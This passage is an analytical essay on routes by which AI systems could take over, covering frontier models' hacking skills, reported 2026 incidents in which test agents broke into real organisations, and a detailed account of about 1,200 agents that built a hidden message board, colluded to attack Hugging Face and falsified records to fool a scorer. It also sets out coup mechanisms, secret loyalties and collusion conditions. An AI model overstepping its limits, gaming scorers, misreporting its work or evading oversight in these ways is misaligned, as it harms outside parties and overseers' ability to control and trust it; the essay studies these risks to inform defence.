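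In other ways, the test may understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling", and a larger budget or better supporting software might improve on it. Many real networks are also less secure than the simulated one. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, but he doesn't think the test proves that they could reliably break into well-protected ones.

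### Attacks on forbidden targets

In all these tests, the model was told what to attack, so they don't show whether it would attack anything else. AISI examined that separately in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes cybersecurity exercises in which another AI simulated the whole environment, so nothing the model did could reach a real computer. A supply-chain attack means slipping harmful code into software that other people install. GPT-5.5 never completed one on a simulated target outside the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and Astra in 29.2%.

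Astra targeted outside projects far less often when its instructions were clearer. In one set of simulations described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, it did so in 60 of 499 runs when nobody had told it whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the researchers forbade internet use. Astra also often asked for permission. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

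OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. The company gave models very hard tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra never did, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. Both results may be right, because Astra may have learned to leave a test's security systems alone without learning a general rule about other people's property. Part of the increase that AISI found may also reflect skill, since a model has to be able to complete an attack as well as willing to start one. In either case, a developer can't conclude from good behaviour in one kind of test that a model will behave well in another.

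AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may attack because it thinks the attack would do no real harm, or behave well because it thinks it is being watched.

### Breaches of real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during its cybersecurity tests. Someone had mistakenly left a test environment run by another company connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests went back to April, and that a harmful software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

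Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes a similar case at OpenAI. Irregular was testing OpenAI's models against a fictional company, but the models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website with the same name. AISI also lists a Meta model among the systems that went beyond their tests. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in August that the model had hacked another company. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. Help Net Security lists both the Medicare break-in and the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as incidents that happened during testing.

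Mistakes in setting up the tests explain much of what happened. In the Anthropic and Irregular cases, people had told a model to break into something and accidentally given it a way to reach systems outside the test. The model that attacked the website may simply have had the wrong address. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the models were gathering money or making copies of themselves for a later purpose.

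In AISI's own incident in July, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project. This incident is harder to explain as a mistake in the set-up. Lagonsin (2026) notes in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the institute had made the test permissive on purpose. The agent involved strangers even though it had a legitimate way to work on the exercise. Scientific American reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated.

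In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls conduct like this "genie behavior", presumably after the spirits in stories who grant a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. The agents were doing what people had asked for by means that people would have forbidden. This is relevant to takeover because an agent that will deceive a stranger to finish an exercise has shown that it can treat other people's computers as a means to an end, and it could do the same for a more ambitious goal. But a takeover would also require a goal that lasts beyond the exercise, and these cases provide no evidence of one.

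### Isolated military systems

Many of the computers that control weapons have no connection to the internet, so an AI can't reach them just by being good at hacking. The tests provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could get into an isolated system. Zero Energy had no internet connection, but the models started with access to its internal systems. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to test models from both outside and inside the next version of the network. That test would still use a simulated company, which is a different problem from breaking into an isolated missile base.

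The Stuxnet worm reached Iranian machines that were reportedly cut off from the internet, so isolated machines can be broken into. But somebody probably had to carry the worm in, knowingly or not. An AI would need an insider or a compromised supplier, which brings back the problems of bribery and deception. It would also struggle to give orders to a machine it couldn't contact. It could still use the machine for sabotage, but not to command an army, because that requires continual communication.

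Isolation protects a system only if people keep it isolated. ITPro's account of the NCSC's annual report mentions old equipment in the energy industry that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Armed forces also depend on civilian electricity, fuel and telephone companies, whose networks are much more exposed. An AI could hinder a military response by attacking those companies, but this would not give it control of any weapons.

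### Noticing and repairing break-ins

A company that discovers an intruder can disconnect the affected machines and restore its data from backups. To take control through break-ins, an AI would have to avoid discovery for months or return faster than people could remove it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Haigh sees the Zero Energy result as no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Nobody has yet published a test of the newest models against such a team.

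The incidents suggest that people are much quicker at stopping a break-in than at noticing it. AISI contained its July incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. But the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, dates the agents' activity to 25–28 July, so some of it may have gone on for days before the discovery. Anthropic's faulty tests began more than three months before the company disclosed them. Both organisations test AI as part of their work, and most companies would presumably take longer.

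Repairs can be slow as well. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack made some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, unavailable for days. Claimants suffered, but the department kept its authority to decide who gets a pension. An attacker would need to prevent repairs altogether to take that authority away, which would probably require armed force or allies in the government.

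Discovery is a bigger danger to an AI that acts alone than to a criminal. A gang that loses access to one company moves on to the next, but if investigators trace a break-in to a particular model, its developer can stop every copy it hosts. This gives the AI a strong reason to avoid well-guarded systems and prefer victims who don't check closely for intrusions.

### Defenders with AI

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software before an attacker does. OpenAI found two previously unknown flaws while testing Astra and began reporting them to the software's maintainers. It planned to give a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber skills first, then to extend it to more people working on defence. AISI estimates that models whose weights anyone can download trail the best ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those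 released between January and September 2025. Defenders who get early access therefore have roughly four to seven months to prepare before criminals have similar tools.

The head start helps defenders only if they install the repairs. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if nobody can update them. The weak points are mostly familiar. Among large organisations in the NCSC's report, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, such as a deceptive email or the misuse of a valid account. Defenders have known for years how to prevent many of these attacks but often haven't done it. They also have to find and repair every vulnerable machine, because an attacker needs only one.

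In the long run, AI might help defenders more than attackers. A software company can have a model examine every line of a program before selling it, including code that an outsider has to guess at. If models eventually find nearly all the serious flaws, even a more skilled attacker will have few left to exploit. But replacing the world's old software could take many years, and equipment in power stations and factories often stays in use for decades. Until they are replaced, the danger looks greater. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and ITPro reports that hostile states would probably carry them out.

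The head start also offers less protection against a misaligned AI than against criminals. Criminals have to wait for a model like Astra to become available, but a misaligned successor to Astra would have its skills as soon as it was trained. Its developer would be the first potential victim, and could defend itself only with older models or other copies of the same one. An older model may not understand the attack, and a copy may share the attacker's goals.

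## Routes through large numbers of human-level AIs acting together

A takeover by human-level AIs would depend on a great many of them colluding, which means cooperating towards an end their operators did not set. Separate AI systems could collude, and so could copies of the same model. A developer that uses copies of a model to guard against that same model therefore has to hope that the copies won't collude.

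### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky made the case for this route in 2022, using figures from a report by Cotra on how much computation human-level AI might need. He imagines that a company trains a human-level model around 2036. Training a model takes far more computing power than running a copy of it, so the company could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than a thousand times the workforce of Google or Intel, over a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

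The copies then increase their numbers by earning money to pay for more chips and doing research that lets each chip run more copies. Karnofsky thinks the population could quickly reach billions. Most of the AIs behave well in the meantime, because a few AIs would fail if they rebelled alone. The AIs also need human allies and at least one base that people can't shut down, where they can build up enough military equipment to defeat everyone else.

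Karnofsky also considers a world where people deliberately run very few human-level AIs. He thinks this could be even more dangerous, because the world would still be full of chips that could run them. A single AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. It could also find some human allies and start earning money to rent more servers. From the outside, this might look like a few people running a trading firm.

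### How many copies a company could run

The number of copies follows from a simple formula, where 31.5 million is the number of seconds in a year:

copies for a year = training computation ÷ (computation per second per copy × 31.5 million)

Karnofsky assumes that training a human-level AI would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running each copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run about 320 million copies for a year, a figure he rounds to 300 million. If a large 2025 model took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the same calculation gives only about 160,000 copies.

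Running a human-level AI may take much more computing power than Karnofsky assumed. The blogger caseymilkweed, in *Compute as People*, estimates that current models need about half an hour on an H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, to do an hour of expert work, counting only tasks they can already do. The H100's rated speed is 1,979 trillion operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Matching an expert's pace would therefore take half a chip, or about 10^15 operations a second, which is ten times Karnofsky's figure and close to the central estimate in Cotra's report.

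| Running cost of one copy | Operations per second | Copies, 2025 model (5 × 10^26) | Copies, Karnofsky's model (10^30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10^14 | 160,000 | 320 million |
| Half an H100 | 10^15 | 16,000 | 32 million |
| One H100 | 2 × 10^15 | 8,000 | 16 million |
| Eight H100s | 1.6 × 10^16 | 1,000 | 2 million |

The estimates range from a thousand copies to 320 million, mostly because Karnofsky's future model takes 2,000 times as much computation to train as the 2025 one. The number running at once could be higher than the table shows. If training took three months, the same machines could run four times as many copies. Chips also usually train models well below their rated speed, so the last three rows may be too low by a further factor of two or three.

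One of Karnofsky's readers objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run the model. Karnofsky replied that if investors would pay for a speculative project, they would probably pay as much again once it had worked. This seems right, and it also means that the amount of compute used for training doesn't limit how many copies could run. A model that could do most office jobs would soon be running on any chips its owner could rent.

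### How many AI workers today's chips could support

The number of chips in the world limits how many AI workers can run at once. Caseymilkweed uses Epoch's figure of about 4 million H100 equivalents for Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024. At half a chip per worker, those chips could have done the work of at most 8 million people, even if they were used for nothing else. That is less than 1% of the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers.

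Other estimates measure different things. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), an Epoch AI article, compares the number of tokens (pieces of words) that OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a person processes when reading, thinking and writing. It concludes that OpenAI alone could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. A calculation in the same article gives 7 million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for the whole world in early 2026. It assumes that each AI works 40 hours a week, so the same chips could run only about 1.6 million copies day and night.

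These estimates vary so much partly because, as *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* points out, nobody has good measurements of how many tokens a given amount of useful work requires. Rough estimates for a day of an analyst's work run from 7 million tokens to 1.3 billion. The highest figure implies almost 200 times fewer workers than the lowest.

But the supply of chips is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. That would raise caseymilkweed's estimate from 8 million AI workers to 24 million, and if the stock kept tripling every year, there could be as many AI workers as human knowledge workers during 2029. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast progress, projects larger gains from better software. In that scenario, by the end of 2027 a leading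 company runs a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. That is as much thinking as 50 million copies could do at human speed, or about 830 million if the company used all its chips.

Today's AIs therefore can't outnumber people, even if all of them colluded, but a smaller population could still matter. *Counting AGIs* notes that thousands to tens of thousands of researchers have driven recent progress in AI, and that a similar number of human-level AIs should speed it up substantially. Even 16,000 copies might be enough. They could then use the technological route, or make themselves cheaper to run and so more numerous, unless progress stalled at around human level, which the article considers possible.

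### What the copies would need in order to coordinate

A million AIs that each do their own job are no more dangerous to a government than a million office workers. To act together, they need a shared aim, a way to communicate, a signal to begin, and enough loyalty that none of them warns people.

Identical copies of an AI might need very little communication to coordinate a takeover. If each could work out what the others would do, they could all act after the same public event, such as a war or the announcement that a new model will replace them. But if a thousand copies misread the signal and acted a month early, people would investigate the rest.

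AIs' biggest advantage over people may be loyalty. A human conspiracy of thousands has thousands of separate chances of betrayal, because each member grew up differently and has different friends and fears. Copies of one model are much more alike. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of being the kind that reports a plot. If all copies of a model behave alike, a plot among copies of one model has a 95% chance of staying secret, however many copies there are. If the plot instead involves one model from each of five companies, and their chances of reporting it are independent, the chance of secrecy falls to 77%.

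But copies don't always behave alike, because they see different things. If each copy had an independent one-in-a-million chance of reporting the plot, a million copies would have only a 37% chance of keeping it secret. The more AIs a plan needs, the more likely it is that one of them will be in an unusual situation that leads it to reveal the plot.

Copies may also have different goals, for example if each wants to finish its own task. Readers of Karnofsky's essay asked why AIs trained for different purposes would be less varied than people, and whether even a small difference in goals might break up an alliance. Karnofsky saw no clear answer, but he thought it reasonably likely that AIs developed by very similar methods would share many goals, or would cooperate more easily with each other than with people.

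Developers can make collusion harder by limiting what copies can send each other and reading the messages they do send. This may not be enough if AIs learn steganography, which is hiding messages in innocent-looking text. TakeoverBench cites research on collusion that includes this technique. Developers can also send copies false invitations to revolt. A copy that receives an invitation can't easily tell whether it came from another copy or from a developer testing it, and if developers run such tests often, accepting isn't worth the risk.

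### Rival AIs and the balance of power

Karnofsky argues that if AIs in general have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans. In that case, he doesn't accept the argument that no group of AIs could win because many companies and governments have advanced AI and the others would stop it. He does accept that argument as a reply to many stories about a single powerful AI.

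That answers the objection only if most of the AIs are misaligned. If one company's models are loyal to people, they add to the human side and could be very useful for finding out what the other AIs are doing. Chips would be available to run them, since Epoch finds that the leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI computing power. This protection may be shrinking, because OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If it kept growing at that rate while the world's total tripled each year, OpenAI's share would double in about two and a half years.

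Misaligned AIs at different companies might also make a deal. If the copies within each company already act together, only a handful of parties have to agree on how to share power, and people often manage agreements of that size. One party might prefer a deal with humans and expose the others. But if several AIs accused each other of plotting, people would have to work out which accusations were true. They could easily check an accusation that pointed to a hidden server or a payment, but perhaps not one that depended on reading a million lines of code, especially if they could check the code only with help from the AIs they suspected.

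A balance of power among AIs might also protect the AIs from each other without protecting people. Human societies have checks and balances, and coups and civil wars still happen. If AIs did most of the work and operated most of the weapons, people might own a lot of property they couldn't defend. They could then lose a war between two groups of AIs, whichever group won, much as local rulers lost Peru to Spaniards who were fighting each other.

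### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence on whether AIs would collude comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI published a technical report in August. METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a separate investigation at OpenAI's offices and described their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

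OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages on a server that supplied all the agents with software, and asked the others for ideas. More than 50 agents were using this message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

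The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't submit it straight away, because they thought an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, and Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have got perfect scores immediately. Instead, the agents began several large projects to deceive the scorer. One agent with a big computing budget gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents divided these up further. The agents developed rules about who could change shared files and who could veto a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

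On 11 July an agent found a way to get private files from Hugging Face. Within hours, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board had joined the attack. They gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems and downloaded private code and data.

The two reports differ somewhat on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer, while 89 also hoped to find solutions or other agents' records. Interest in the scorer seems the better explanation for most agents, since they could already calculate the flags, but many had both motives, and both were aimed at passing a test.

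### What the attack shows about collusion

The agents met all four conditions for coordination without anyone telling them to. They shared an aim because their tasks were similar, and they built their own way to communicate even though OpenAI had tried to isolate them. Proof that one agent could read Hugging Face's files served as a signal, and hundreds of agents then stopped what they were doing.

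None of the 1,200 agents warned a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. If each agent had independently had even a 1% chance of warning someone, the chance that none would do so was about one in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was much lower or the agents were far from independent. But some of them thought they had no way to report what they saw, and they didn't look for one. A developer could find out how much this mattered by repeating the test with an easy way for agents to contact a person.

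One agent refused because it recognised the activity as malicious. Many others knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, sometimes on the grounds that their peers were doing it.

The agents also made sacrifices for each other. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the group. Others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. This behavior is evidence against the idea that copies with separate tasks won't cooperate, although many of the volunteers thought they had already failed and so had little to lose.

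OpenAI's training probably made all this more likely. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so cooperation extended to a second model. On 19 July, agents running on a third model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the software server. All three models came from OpenAI, so the attack doesn't show whether rival companies' models would help each other.

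The records were often millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on AI to read them. They used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that these agents had "significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The investigators didn't catch the agents lying, but they can't rule out that the agents misled them.

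### What the attack does not show about takeover

The agents had no apparent aim beyond the test. They did not try to earn money or set up a base that would outlast their tasks, and many were willing to let their own runs end. Karnofsky's route also needs human allies, and the agents were surprisingly restrained about approaching people. One agent could have emailed a researcher to ask for access to some data. It asked the other agents first, and it sent nothing after one of them vetoed the idea as social engineering (getting access by manipulating people).

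They were also easy to stop. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. A group seeking control would have needed copies running somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach.

Wijk and colleagues found that coordination between the agents sometimes broke down into conflict. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Several predicted when their machines would restart, based on very little evidence, and were wrong. An alliance that has to deceive governments for years is unlikely to succeed if it makes many mistakes like these.

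OpenAI adds that it had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. In later tests, the agents' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that customers get. This reduction would matter less if the company ran a hundred times as many agents.

Cotra, who helped investigate, is more worried. Six months before the attack, the typical publicly known cheating involved single agents altering tests or looking up answers. She feels that with this attack, AI has gone more than halfway from there to a full takeover. She expects that within six months of the report, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. The group could disable the systems meant to detect it, recruit each new model, and gradually take control of the company while people kept supplying it with chips.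 She worries that the agents in this attack were hardly trying to deceive humans and might easily have done so if they had wanted to.

Other people asked how this would lead to a takeover so soon, since most known ways to seize power would still be unavailable. Cotra's six-month figure applies only to the hidden group, and the later steps depend on how much work and authority people hand over. Her measure of distance is also hard to defend, because nobody knows how long the remaining steps would take. Her claim about secrecy has better support. The agents worked hard at falsifying their own records to fool the scorer, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries. The same techniques could fool a human reader.

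### Missed warnings

A common objection to Karnofsky's argument is that people would notice early attempts and stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but they let the test continue. Agents then overloaded the software server, and on 5 July staff found that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Its incident responders had not understood that the agents were communicating with each other.

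Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on 20 July, a week after the break-in had ended. Each sign of it had looked like a technical fault or an ordinary security problem. An AI that wanted to hide would presumably leave fewer signs.

People may respond better next time, now that they know what to look for. One of Karnofsky's readers argued that people have more reason to unite against a takeover than they do in a civil war, because a takeover would be bad for almost everyone, while many people expect to gain from a civil war. This helps only once people agree that a takeover is under way.

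### Shutting down AIs that are in use everywhere

OpenAI took days to switch off the models involved, even after it understood what had happened. It stopped the test on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. Only a few employees had been using the main model, and no customer depended on it.

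Shutting down a model that does the accounts for thousands of companies and helps to run hospitals would be much harder. If AIs did half of a country's work, switching them all off could cut its output by about half just when it needed to fight. Karnofsky thinks this could decide the outcome, even if the AIs in ordinary jobs won no battles. People would have to stop using those AIs because they couldn't trust them, while the AIs at a secure base kept working at full strength.

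A government might therefore hesitate to switch the AIs off, particularly if it had evidence against only some of them. It would also worry about rival countries that kept theirs running. These problems are smaller if a country uses several unrelated models, so that it can switch one off and move the most important work to another. That works only if the other models aren't part of the plot and there are enough chips to run them. Companies can also keep people who know how to do the essential jobs, and test whether they still can by switching the AIs off for a day.

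## Routes through authority that people hand to AI

Routes that rely on authority from people require the least skill from each AI, because people supply the access. For example, an AI that pilots an armed drone has to fly well enough to be given that role, then keep it until disobedience would succeed. It doesn't need to hack the drone or persuade a general to lend it.

AIs that control weapons might stop obeying orders. AIs that help a politician or company director seize power might end up holding it themselves. People might also hand over economic and political decisions one at a time until they can no longer take them back, perhaps without any AI having planned it.

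### What the US military is handing over

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), one of the strategy's seven main projects covers agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

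Congress's auditors reviewed ten military and intelligence AI projects, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (*Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır*, 2026). The military's main priority is automatic target recognition. Another project would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers operate together autonomously. The Marine Corps is also testing AI agents to help small units that lose contact with their commanders.

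Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of AI agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). The command also wants an agent for attacking enemy networks that can copy itself to other machines, report back as little as possible, and "operate with minimal human oversight". Help Net Security says it isn't known whether a working version exists. A safety tester would find most of this behaviour alarming in any other AI, and someone who found such an agent on a network it wasn't meant to be on might be unable to tell whether it was acting on the Army's instructions.

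Other uses are closer to office work. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes an agent that cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. The Pentagon is also starting a pilot that uses AI to help manage military secrets (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, 2026). This matters because secrecy rules determine who can see evidence of a problem, including one with an AI.

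Most of these projects are plans, trials or tools that assist people, and none puts an AI in command of an army. They are good evidence that the US military wants AI to act faster and with less supervision, but weaker evidence about how much authority AI has now.

### AIs that stop obeying

AIs could seize a country without controlling its whole army. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too. Misaligned AIs might not be loyal to those institutions, and copies of one model might coordinate more easily than soldiers.

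However, this comparison may make a takeover look too easy. Coups often succeed by convincing everyone that they can't fail, so that other soldiers stand aside. Soldiers may also be reluctant to shoot their comrades, but would probably be more willing to shoot machines.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes how leaders might discover the problem. They issue an order, and the armed forces, which depend on automated systems, ignore it. They then order an emergency response, but that depends on the same systems. This requires enough AIs to pass the army's tests and disobey at about the same time, but none of them needs to be a brilliant strategist.

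Forethought recommends that people keep a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons that works regardless of what the AI has learned. Armed forces may resist this, because an enemy who discovered the shutdown signal could disable their weapons. The switch also wouldn't stop a drone that keeps fighting after it loses contact with its commanders, because the drone couldn't receive the signal. Engineers could design the drone to stop whenever it loses contact, but that would make it useless for some of the missions where autonomy helps most.

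Forethought also recommends dividing command of these weapons among several people and using AI from several independent companies to develop them. Having several weapons manufacturers wouldn't help much if they all used the same company's AI to design their products. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff now have a choice of assistants, but we can infer little from that about which models will control weapons.

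Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, and Forethought wants military AIs to do the same, even when a leader insists that the orders are legal. But if a fleet of drones refused to take off during a constitutional crisis, it could be hard to tell whether it was upholding the law or choosing which government survived. Forethought tentatively suggests a clearer rule, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on their own country's citizens. Under that rule, only human troops could put down an uprising by citizens.

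### AIs that help a faction seize power

A coup in which people use AI can turn into an AI takeover if the AIs have goals of their own. Forethought studies AIs that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design and political strategy. Less capable AIs might be enough for a president who already commands an army, while a company director who had to build an army first would need far more help.

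Forethought describes three ways AI could make coups easier. The first is replacing human staff with AIs loyal to one person. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. In one of Forethought's examples, an army trains robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority. The robots then follow some of his illegal orders.

The second route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order the AIs that build its next model to make that model secretly loyal to him. Each model could then do the same to its successor, until the company sold a secretly loyal model to the army. Forethought thinks this would be very difficult today, because it would take a lot of technical work that other people would probably notice. It would become easier once AIs did most of that work.

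The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they restrict access to dangerous capabilities for good reasons. If AI began to improve much faster, a few months' lead could give a handful of people far better planning, hacking and weapons research than anyone else had.

Some of these mechanisms would also work for a misaligned AI, while others require a human leader.

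| Mechanism | Does it need a human leader? | What a misaligned AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing staff with loyal AIs | Yes, someone with authority has to order it | Take the jobs and obey until it no longer needs the leader |
| Secret loyalties | No | Train later models to share its own goals |
| Exclusive access | No, but a leader's secrecy helps | Hide how capable it is, even from the leader |
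| Hacking military AI | No | Take command of the weapons itself, if it is skilled enough |
| Emergency powers and appointments | Yes, someone has to hold office | Influence how the leader uses them |

Secret loyalty carries over most directly to AI takeover, because AIs that can make the next model loyal to a company director can make it loyal to themselves instead. Forethought also imagines officers hacking the AI system that most of the army uses for advice, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup already has wide support. A misaligned system could do this without being hacked.

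A leader who plans a coup also has trouble supervising his AIs, because most people would oppose him and he can't ask many of them to check what the AIs are doing. Each official he replaces with AI leaves one fewer person who could resist the AIs later. Forethought thinks such a coup might succeed temporarily, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". The leader would then be like Cortés's local allies, who helped win a war and ended up under Spanish rule.

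The AIs might let the leader keep his title, since they could still need a human to sign treaties and reassure other governments. If he could dismiss them, a person has seized power, but if he couldn't and they had goals that people would reject, an AI takeover has already happened, even if he doesn't know it.

This route fails if the leader realises that the AIs are misaligned, because he then has little reason to trust them with a coup. Independent audits for hidden goals could expose both loyalty to a plotter and an AI's own plans. Forethought also suggests recording a digital fingerprint of each model straight after training, which would reveal later tampering but not a loyalty acquired during training.

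It is harder to decide whether a government should put all advanced AI development into one project. A single project could reduce competition between companies and make models harder to steal. But it would leave nobody outside the project with an AI good enough to check its work.

### Christiano's two accounts of failure

AIs can also gain authority without a coup or a mutiny, as companies automate work to save money and AIs gradually come to run large parts of society. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* describes this as a separate way for AIs to gain a decisive advantage.

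Christiano argues that handing authority to AI could go wrong because some goals are easier to measure than others. An AI can learn to persuade voters by trial and error, because it soon finds out whether they were persuaded, but it can't learn to help them vote wisely this way, because nobody can quickly score the results. In his scenario, institutions get much better at whatever they can measure as AI improves. Companies increase their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors get richer on paper, while their advisers mislead them about what their money is achieving.

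People fix some of these problems at first. Eventually the system becomes so complicated that they need AI to design the fixes, and they judge those fixes by simple measures too. They may never agree that something has gone badly wrong, because many of them really are getting richer.

There is already some evidence for the first step. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that fits only the test cases or playing down problems. A whole economy might not fail in the same way. A company that cheats its customers can lose them, or lose a lawsuit years later, while an AI in a test usually has to satisfy only the scorer.

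In Christiano's second account, some AIs seek influence for its own sake. They do well in training because good results get them more responsibility, so training may not weed them out. He doesn't know how often this would happen. These AIs make themselves useful and look harmless for years, although a few fail early. For example, an automated company might run off with its investors' money. If people handle small failures like this well, they may never have a medium-sized one that persuades them to make bigger changes.

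Eventually, society depends on AI so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. The AIs then have less reason to behave as intended, and a war or natural disaster could trigger such a failure. This scenario starts gradually but can end in violence. If machines do most of the fighting by then, people might lose even if united.

### Kulveit and colleagues on losing influence

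*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI sought power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century. If AIs did most of the work, much of that money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people wanted.

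Governments would also depend less on their citizens. Suppose workers provide 80% of a government's revenue. A strike that halved their contribution would cost the government 40% of its income. If AI companies paid most of the tax and workers provided only 10%, the same strike would cost it 5%. The government would also need fewer human soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to act against the public.

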